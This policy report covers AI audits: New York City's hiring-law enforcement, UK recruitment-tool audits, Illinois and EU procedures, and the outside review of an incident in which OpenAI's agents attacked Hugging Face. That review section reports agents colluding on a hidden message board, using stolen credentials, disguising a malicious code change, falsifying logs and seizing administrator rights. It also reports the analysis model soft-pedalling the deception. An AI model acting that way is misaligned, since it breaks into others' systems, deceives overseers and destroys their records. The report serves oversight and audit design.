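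According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the December 2025 report and criticized how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

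The two counts show that the department could have found far more potential violations under the current law. They can't be used to estimate how many employers across the city break it, because 32 companies is a small sample and the 17 cases were only potential violations. Better complaint handling will help, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. A separate state audit found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. The record could reflect better reporting, more use of AI, or both.

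### The UK Information Commissioner's audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sent its own auditors to several developers and providers of AI recruitment tools, all of which had agreed to take part. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed technical and privacy staff. They examined the same topics at each company to compare the results.

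They found problems that an impact ratio would not reveal. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from an application, or even just a name, often without the candidate's knowledge. The ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Some providers had also copied information from millions of profiles on social media and job sites to build databases of potential candidates.

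The ICO made 296 recommendations. The companies fully accepted 97% and partly accepted the rest, though accepting a recommendation doesn't mean they carried it out. The ICO later checked progress at companies with serious outstanding risks. It gave each company its own report and published a summary of the main findings. The ICO (2024) also published questions for organizations to ask before buying such a tool.

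The high acceptance rate is encouraging, but companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more cooperative than those that refuse. The audits also left out generative AI and tools that analyze biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews. Their biggest limitation here is that the ICO did not audit employers, so its auditors could discover that a tool had a discriminatory filter but not how many recruiters had used it. New York's law is better targeted because it applies to employers, although the ICO had the better method of investigation.

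### Who decides that a system is covered

Regulators cannot examine every piece of office software, so companies will often have to decide first whether a rule applies to them. New York City mistakenly let employers make that decision without recording it anywhere. The department does not collect the audits centrally either. By contrast, the FDA keeps a list of the factories it may need to inspect, so it doesn't have to learn of each one from a complaint.

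The EU also lets companies make the first decision. A provider can conclude that a system with a sensitive purpose is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk. Before selling the system, the provider must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register. Officials therefore have a list of exemptions to check, but it includes only those that providers have declared.

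The ICO's UK audits show why companies' descriptions of their own roles should be checked. Several providers had called themselves "processors", which handle personal data on a client's instructions, but were actually "controllers", which decide how and why to use the data and have more legal duties. The ICO looked at what the companies did rather than what their contracts called them.

*Null Compliance* recommends basing coverage on a tool's purpose. Any system that turns job seekers' data into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight the employer claimed to give it, so an employer that gives a score 50% of the weight would be covered as well as one that gives it 51%. The paper also recommends that employers publish their reports in a consistent format in one central place.

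The drawback is that even a tool with little influence would need an audit, so employers would lose a reason to rely less on software. Small employers might also pay for audits of tools that barely affect their decisions. If the city wants to keep exemptions, it should require employers to register every scoring tool and explain why any exempt tool does not need an audit. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of employers and check their explanations against hiring records.

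The same problem could arise with frontier developers. Illinois can check a company's revenue against its accounts, but will find it harder to verify how much computing power went into a model, especially one the developer has not disclosed.

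## What outside reviewers met inside AI companies

There appear to be no public reports yet of a compulsory audit of a frontier developer under the new laws. The first Illinois audits have not happened yet, and the European Commission gained its powers only months ago. The closest evidence comes from reviews that companies agreed to, which show some of the practical problems an auditor will face.

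Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models from outside the company. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR API access to the model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire, according to METR (2026). METR's account of what OpenAI provided did not mention internal records or conversations with staff.

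### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outside researchers work in its offices: Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach.

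On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive the security damage was, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were.

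It also left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The attorney general's claim is only an allegation in a new lawsuit, but the reviewers could not have tested it under the terms they had accepted.

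OpenAI first planned for two days on site. It invited the reviewers back twice after they raised questions about the data.

| Visit | Main purpose | Agent transcripts available | Limit on AI analysis (tokens, or word fragments, per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | Initial investigation | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | Learn how OpenAI had built the datasets; run more experiments | The same 285 | 180 million |
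| 15–16 August | Fill gaps in the data | A further set of 1,196, with some overlap | 400 million |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set was useful for studying the attack, but it could easily have missed agents that used the message board without joining in. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for any agent in the test that had used the main board during the period.

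The extra time let the reviewers correct at least one basic misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organized much of the group's work.

The reviewers also independently checked how complete the new data was by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had gaps, so the reviewers could read a little over 90% of the activity.

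The reviewers could not run the main model involved, an unreleased one that accounted for 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the fuller set. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the reviewers from testing whether the model would repeat what it had done in the transcripts.

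The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each dataset. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The reviewers estimated the times themselves and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Another problem was that the agents under investigation had tampered with some of the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, apparently as small experiments. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers running it. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way but could not rule it out.

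**AI tools.** Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens each, so the reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the material. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 in free credits for this, though METR took no payment for the work. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the reviewers had to rely on much of it without being able to check it fully.

Some of Sol's work was wrong. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart, and it once reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to repeat agents' accounts of events uncritically. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. When the reviewers had Sol look again, it suggested that its first summary might have been too harsh, because other agents had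 approved the change.

Sol had also taken part in the incident. The reviewers found no sign that it had lied to them about what the transcripts contained, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They believed a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes, but said they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without Sol.

METR has described what a thorough investigation of an AI incident would need, according to The Decoder. The reviewers got only part of it.

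| What METR says investigators need | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them only on the last visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
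| Searches of training data for similar behavior | None; how the behavior arose in training was outside the agreed scope |

The reviewers praised OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and the company gave them far more than it had first planned. But OpenAI could have stopped after two days, which would have left them with 285 transcripts that the company had selected. The reviewers also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected their judgment when drafting and editing the report, although they stood by their conclusions.

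### The agreements announced since

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic said its first would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. When Reuters reported on the negotiations in October, Anthropic had not settled what evaluators could see or how they would report it.

One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. The bar on working for a competitor is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, despite the shortage of assessors. Having an employee sit in on interviews could do more harm, because staff might be reluctant to criticize their employer in front of a colleague.

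OpenAI had meanwhile published seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organizations, each with a different task:

- *Apollo Research* will place a team of six at OpenAI to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
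- *METR* will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. A second assessment, of the company's monitoring, is agreed only in outline.
- *Transluce*, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- *Goodfire*, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behavior.

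*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes many of the terms, and Mother Jones describes others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of a single agreement.

| Reviewer and company | Time allowed | What the reviewer can see | Who picks the interviewees | Grounds for refusing access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
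| METR and Redwood, OpenAI (completed) | Six days over three visits | Copy of the message board; about 1,300 transcripts; GPT-5.6 Sol | Reviewers asked to meet staff investigating the incident | No general list; OpenAI had locked away the main model | Wijk and colleagues |
| Apollo, OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring systems; flagged behavior | OpenAI | Technical infeasibility, security risks, protection of intellectual property | thezvi; Mother Jones |
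| Transluce, OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documents | OpenAI approves researchers in advance | No list; OpenAI decides on each request for more | Transluce; Mother Jones |
| METR, OpenAI | Not reported | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Not reported | Not reported | thezvi |
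| Goodfire, OpenAI | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not reported | Not reported | Mother Jones |
| Faculty, Anthropic | Unsettled in October | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Reuters |

OpenAI can refuse Apollo's requests on broad grounds. Almost any internal document at an AI company could contain intellectual property, and OpenAI would decide whether the concern was serious enough to withhold it. Transluce has no list of grounds it can use to contest a refusal, but it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This will let readers judge the refusals, at least in outline.

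Transluce can also appeal a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise a concern with the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of the organization that oversees OpenAI, so this is weaker than an appeal to a regulator or a court.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team in advance and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment and desks.

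Goodfire's position is different because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. thezvi sees the arrangement as much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should count for less as an outside check because Goodfire will help fix the models it examines.

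### The dispute over "employee-like access"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Several AI safety researchers said the November agreements fell far short of that promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

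The limits on talking with employees may matter more than the limits on documents. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An engineer not on the list therefore could not report a hidden problem to Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

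Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticized the terms. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. All three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired them over improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. The firings, justified or not, could make other employees more cautious with assessors.

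OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept its pledge. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, although it describes the pilot as a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Mother Jones, one of the sharper critics, discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright. The reviews still have some value. Apollo's six people will have four months with unreleased models and training data, far more than METR had in June. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but rejects the claim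 that OpenAI has kept its promise.

In October, METR had proposed a much broader assessment, meant to establish the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. It said that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. They could then design new experiments as well as read OpenAI's results. METR also wanted to examine internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR, which begins with a single training run, is narrower than the proposal.

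*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, an independent research organization that studies AI policy, makes similar demands. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessment would cover how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they act as their developers intend. A six-week pilot could test part of that, but it would not detect changes in the company's practices after it ended.

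Evaluators also issued a public letter in September setting out minimum conditions for their work: broad access, independent control over findings, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### What a legal duty would change

If the law required companies to admit reviewers, reviewers would not need an invitation. A company could not end an investigation after two days because the questions had become awkward, and reviewers would have less reason to worry that a critical report would discourage other companies from letting them in. Some of that worry would remain in Illinois, where developers choose their auditors.

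The law can also require auditors to examine questions that a company would rather avoid. Thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, which is an Illinois auditor's main task. But that auditor would have no clear duty to find out why a group of agents attacked Hugging Face.

Neither the Illinois audit provisions nor Article 92 of the EU AI Act mentions interviews, so a company required to undergo an audit could still choose which employees the reviewer interviews. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to let the reviewer speak privately to any employee and protect employees who answer. They would also have to provide quick mediation of access disputes, as Brundage and colleagues propose, because a six-week review could end before a court heard the case.

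The locked-away model is a harder case. A regulator could order a developer to make such a model available, but someone would still have to decide whether it was safe to run and with what precautions.

Even with legal powers, reviewers would find 1,300 enormous transcripts hard to read and couldn't count on an AI tool to summarize them reliably. They will probably keep needing such tools, and they should avoid depending on one from the company under review. Sending the transcripts to a competitor's model would expose trade secrets. Reviewers could avoid both problems by running a capable model with published weights on a secure machine at the developer's site, though they would still have to check its work.

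Better record-keeping would help with the missing times and falsified entries. Rules could require AI developers to log each action their agents take and when, on systems the agents cannot alter, much as drug factories keep batch records. The requirement would have to apply before an incident, because an investigator who arrives afterward can demand only the records that exist.

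## Grading findings and hearing the developer's reply

Suppose an auditor at an AI company finds no record that anyone approved a model before staff began using it. To turn this observation into a finding, the auditor has to identify a rule that required the approval and confirm that the record isn't just filed elsewhere. The company should have a chance to answer, since it may hold evidence the auditor never saw. The auditor also has to judge how serious the failure is, because a missing signature on a small update matters much less than a missing safety review of the company's most capable model.

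Illinois law lists what an auditor must report but has almost nothing on grading the severity of findings or hearing the developer's reply. The EU gives developers a detailed right of reply, but its procedural rules don't contain a severity scale either.

### What an Illinois audit report must contain

The Illinois General Assembly put the list in Section 10 of the act, which also contains the duties the auditor checks.

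| Part of the report | What the auditor must supply | What the act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 | How much failure is too much |
| Deviations | Each material deviation, with an explanation and its rationale | What makes a deviation material |
| Recommendations | Any ways to improve the developer's policies and processes for compliance | Whether the developer must adopt them, and by when |
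| Internal controls | A detailed assessment, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and power to act | What else counts as a control |
| People and conflicts | Who did the work, their conflicts of interest, and how the firm manages conflicts | Which conflicts, apart from financial interests, are too serious |
| Methods | How the auditor worked and what kind of information they reviewed | How much testing is enough |
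| Signature | The lead auditor's certification of the results | What expertise the lead auditor personally needs |

In financial auditing, an error is usually material if it could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. An AI auditor could similarly ask whether a failure would change a reader's view of how well the company controls catastrophic risk. But the act does not require this test or any other. One auditor might report a two-week delay in a safety review while another might leave it out, and both could claim to have followed the law. The act also doesn't specify whether a developer can have a material deviation and still have "substantially complied".

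Usually only the developer knows why it departed from a rule, so the auditor will have to ask before reporting the reason. This is the closest the act comes to giving the developer a right of reply. The developer has no right to see a draft or to have its answer printed, and the act sets no deadline for correcting anything.

The act is also vague about internal controls. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the act does not define the term and only mentions the senior staff who appear to be responsible for carrying out the framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that controls could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, procedures for escalating incidents, and regular internal reviews. These suggestions are sensible, but a company could adopt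 them all on paper without following them in practice, so an auditor would learn more by asking when the safety officer last tried to delay a release and what happened.

The EU's Code of Practice, which model providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has a fuller list. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Roughly, the board supervises, named managers answer for particular risks, specialists advise them and watch for problems, and somebody independent checks the result. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An Illinois auditor could use this list to ask, for example, whether the person checking a safety test could get the computing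 power to rerun it.

The auditor's findings will also depend on how precisely the developer worded its framework. An auditor will struggle to show that a developer broke a promise to assess models "as appropriate", but one access log could prove a breach if the developer promised an assessment before more than 50 employees use a model. Because the act makes it a violation for a developer not to follow its own framework, developers have a reason to keep their promises vague.

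The EU is starting to provide outside criteria for assessing high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has recognized the first technical standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on quality management. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the act's quality-management rules. Illinois auditors have no comparable standard for judging a frontier developer's framework.

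### The EU steps before a fine

The AI Office begins by sending model providers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

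The Commission can then open formal proceedings, which may end in a fine. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, over the break-ins by their AI agents. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although the AI Act has exemptions for research. Any proceedings could clarify how far those exemptions extend.

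Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, a provisional account of what the company did wrong. The Commission's implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out this procedure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The company must have at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft regulation had allowed as few as 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The company can request more time if it gives reasons and asks before the deadline, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The regulation does not mention an oral hearing.

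The reply can run to 50 pages, not counting annexes that only supply evidence. At the maximum of 4,700 characters a page, that is roughly 40,000 words, so the page limit should rarely be a problem. But a company might run short of time, because repeating a complicated model test to show that the Commission had misread the result could take more than three weeks.

Once the company has the preliminary findings, it can ask for access to the Commission's file to see the evidence it needs for its reply. It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Lawyers, economists and technical experts the company has named in advance can normally see the rest of the file without redactions. They cannot be its employees, and they may not tell the company what the confidential documents contain.

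This protects other businesses, since the file might include a competitor's documents or a customer's complaint. It could also make a technical defense harder. If a customer's log appears to show the model leaking private data, the developer's engineers might be able to explain it within an hour, but only the outside expert can read it. The expert has a week after getting access to ask for a version the engineers can see, and the Commission will agree only if that version is indispensable to the company's defense.

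Even the outside experts cannot see some documents, including the internal papers of the Commission and its scientific panel. An expert who goes to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the confidential material.

The Commission has proposed similar rules for finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a model developer's own chatbot. Consultation on the draft was due to close on 9 November, and adoption was planned by the end of the year (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

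If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings. When the case began with a complaint from a business that builds on the model, that business can comment first. The Commission can reopen a case if:

- the measures it requested turn out not to work
- the company breaks a binding commitment
- the decision to close relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the model's risks change significantly

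A developer therefore can't permanently close the matter by promising repairs it never makes. But somebody has to notice the broken promise, and the regulation does not schedule any checks.

### Three findings at an invented developer

The company, events and deadlines in this example are invented. An auditor in Illinois visits a large developer in March 2028, makes three observations and grades them on a scale adapted from the one European drug inspectors use:

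- *Critical*: the failure has contributed to catastrophic harm or creates a significant risk of it.
- *Major*: the failure could stop the company from noticing or controlling a serious risk.
- *Minor*: any other departure from the rules.

| Observation | Requirement | Evidence | Grade | Correction and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff used an unreleased model without a risk assessment | The developer's framework requires one before extensive internal use | Logs show 300 users since 3 February; no assessment on file by 13 March | Critical | Suspend the model within 24 hours and assess it before restoring access; within 30 days, make the system block any unassessed model |
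| The incident log is incomplete | The framework tells staff to log every incident | Nine of 40 incidents in the security team's records are missing from the log | Major | Within 3 days, check whether any should have gone to the state; fill the gaps within 14 days; link the two systems within 60 |
| The contact page is out of date | The act requires a way for people to contact the developer | A test email bounced | Minor | Correct the address within 5 working days |

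The developer replies that it assessed an earlier version of the model in November. The auditor compares that version with the current one and finds that the new version can run code for hours without supervision, which the old one could not, so the finding stays critical. If the versions had been nearly identical, the auditor might reasonably have lowered the grade. The developer also proves that two of the nine missing incidents were duplicates. The auditor changes the number to seven but keeps the grade. The developer fixes the contact page the same afternoon.

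The other grades could also change in different circumstances. The incomplete log would be critical if one of the missing entries recorded a model deceiving the people monitoring it. The dead email address might be major if outside researchers had no other way to report a dangerous fault.

The corrections deal with causes as well as symptoms. Assessing this one model would not stop staff from using the next one too early, so the auditor also asks for an automatic block. The auditor returns to check the block by trying to open an unassessed test model. Three months later, the auditor compares a fresh sample of security records with the incident log. Another email is enough to check the contact page.

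Under the Illinois act, the missing assessment and the incomplete log would very probably be material deviations. The contact page probably would not, so the auditor could leave it out. The act does not prohibit an auditor from using these three grades, but another firm might use five or none, and readers could not easily compare the reports. The lack of a common scale would also make the attorney general's job harder, because penalties depend on the severity of the violation.

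### How findings lose their force

The auditor in the example could have written that the developer met 37 of 40 requirements. That would sound like a good result, even though 300 people had used a powerful model for more than five weeks without anyone having assessed it. Auditors can reduce the risk of misleading readers by starting with the most dangerous failure and explaining what could happen if the developer doesn't fix it.

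A case involving Meta suggests that a company can keep producing safety reports while a danger persists. In preliminary findings under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission said Meta had not properly analyzed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission pointed to evidence that this risk had stayed largely the same across Meta's first four annual risk reports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. The law also requires independent audits of platforms this large, according to the law firm Cooley. Meta can still contest the findings, which don't show what its auditors missed.

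Another failure is to accept a correction without going back to check it. In Illinois, the next check might be the following year's audit, possibly by a different firm, and the act does not require the new auditor to check whether the developer followed the old recommendations. The UK regulator did better in its audits of recruitment tools by following up on the most serious risks.

Illinois could require a written correction plan within 30 days of the report and a return visit for every critical or major finding. This would take more of the few qualified auditors' time, but minor findings would need only a photograph or a test email. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins in 2028, which would give a company time to fix its controls before its first official report.

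Developers will also have reasons to argue over wording. Cooley warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows why the wording of each finding matters to developers. A developer might ask the auditor to change "Staff used the model without a risk assessment" to "the company could improve the timing of its assessments". An auditor who wants next year's contract may be more willing to accept the softer version.

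The Illinois act does little to prevent this. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the act does not mention drafts, so the auditor and developer could apparently exchange them for months before the 30 days began. No Illinois reports exist yet, so it is too early to tell whether auditors will give in. Even the unpaid reviewers of the Hugging Face attack felt some of this pressure.

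Developers should be able to correct facts in a draft, as the developer in the example rightly did with the duplicate incidents, so banning all discussion of drafts would be a mistake. A better rule would make the auditor record every change of grade and the reason for it. The developer's objections could then appear beside the finding in its own words, leaving the auditor's wording unchanged.

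## Deciding what to publish

Even if an auditor describes a failure accurately and grades it sensibly, whether the public hears about it depends on four decisions: what to publish, when to publish it, who publishes it, and who controls the redactions (the passages removed before publication). Control of the redactions can undermine the other three. A law may require publication within a month, but the public will learn little from the report if the company that failed the audit can black out the failures.

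### Drug inspection records

The FDA makes all four decisions about its own inspections. It posts warning letters on a dedicated web page and also puts recalls and import alerts online, according to GMP Compliance's *Free Access to FDA 483s*. It posts only some Form 483s, the investigators' lists of observations, either at its own discretion or because people often ask for them. Readers can get the rest by filing a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records.

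The agency also sends untitled letters about violations it does not consider serious enough for a warning letter. It does not have to post these letters, but some of its offices do.

A Form 483 warrants more caution than a warning letter because investigators write it before the company has replied, and the FDA may later decide that an observation was mistaken or trivial. But selective posting leaves large gaps, even in the worst cases. In fiscal year 2025, roughly twice as many quality inspections ended in "official action indicated" as led to warning letters. Readers of the FDA's public database could see that the other factories had failed, but not why.

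The FDA can also withhold records while an enforcement case is open, because releasing them might interfere with the case. It normally gives the company the investigators' long report only after closing the inspection. Warning letters can be published soon after the FDA sends them. The letter to the Tianjin company went online after 20 days, and most of the delay in that case came earlier, while the FDA was deciding what to do.

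FDA staff, not the company, black out trade secrets before releasing a record, but the public may still not get the facts it needs. In 2025, ProPublica reported that the FDA was blacking out drug names in its inspection records. A patient could read that a factory had dirty equipment without learning whether it made their medicine.

Drug names are public, but the link between a drug and the factory that makes it is commercially sensitive. Many companies pay others to make their products and would prefer that competitors not know which manufacturers they use. For a patient, however, that link is the most useful fact in an inspection report. An AI audit could omit the equivalent information by reporting a serious fault in "Model B" without identifying the product that runs on it.

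In the EU, anyone can search the EudraGMDP database for a factory's certificate or a statement of non-compliance. The statement describes the failure and the action the authority has taken or proposed, such as a recall. The database does not include the inspectors' full reports.

The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects medicine factories, including those that supply international aid programs. It publishes a report on each site it finds compliant, leaving out confidential details, and can issue a public notice of concern about a site with serious unresolved problems. The reports on compliant sites are useful because they describe what inspectors examined in an acceptable factory, which gives readers something to compare with the bad factories described in warning letters.

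### What Illinois will make public

Under the law enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer will have 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions" on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove text where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A note reading "two paragraphs removed for cybersecurity" might be enough.

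Law firms have described officials' access to the report differently. DLA Piper says no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted report. This is right, because the enacted wording gives officials access to the report "with redactions, upon request". Latham & Watkins omits that clause but mentions the redacted copy that the developer must send. The clause adds little, because officials will already have received that copy.

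The act also exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general. Legislators apparently expected officials to hold such a report sometimes, perhaps because a developer had volunteered it or the attorney general had obtained it in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so a court could still order the company to produce it.

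This arrangement makes the limits on redaction hard to enforce. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer fails to publish a compliant document, but would have to suspect an improper redaction without seeing the redacted text. The auditor would know, but the developer can require the auditor to keep it confidential. A safety employee might also know, and the version of the bill that the Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, protects such employees if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general. It would be much simpler to give officials the full report automatically. The exemption from freedom-of-information requests already answers the main objection, that the report might then become public.

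The developer also writes the summary, which is the only part many people will read. The developer has some reason to be honest, because the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how it has followed its framework. If the auditor listed five material deviations, a summary claiming full compliance would be hard to defend as reasonable and made in good faith. The developer could, with less legal risk, mention the deviations in the last paragraph, after a long account of its commitment to safety.

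Even with the 30-day deadline, the public may not learn of a problem until months after an auditor finds it. If an auditor found a fault in February and delivered the report in November, the public might first read about it in December, because the act does not require an earlier public warning. Officials would hear sooner about a fault that had led to a critical safety incident, but incident reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

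The exemption also covers the auditor's notes, employees' reports, and the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to the state. From January 2029, the agency will send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the state's rules cover so few developers, the agency may have to keep these totals vague so that readers can't guess which company is involved.

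Illinois avoids one of New York City's mistakes. The Senate's version requires the agency to publish a list of the large developers registered with it. Readers can compare that list with the audit reports online to see whether a report is missing, which nobody can do for hiring tools in New York City.

### What the EU keeps confidential

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect:

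- intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code
- the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The European Commission's implementing regulation applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to the outside experts the Commission appoints to evaluate models. An expert who finds something alarming must therefore still protect confidential information about the model, and apparently could not publish a separate account without the Commission's agreement.

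Neither Article 78 of the AI Act nor the implementing regulation prohibits the Commission from publishing its conclusions, but neither requires it to. The Act's article on fines for general-purpose models provides for informing a board of member states about the fines, but not the public. By contrast, Article 80 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the Commission to publish its main decisions, including the names of the parties and any penalties.

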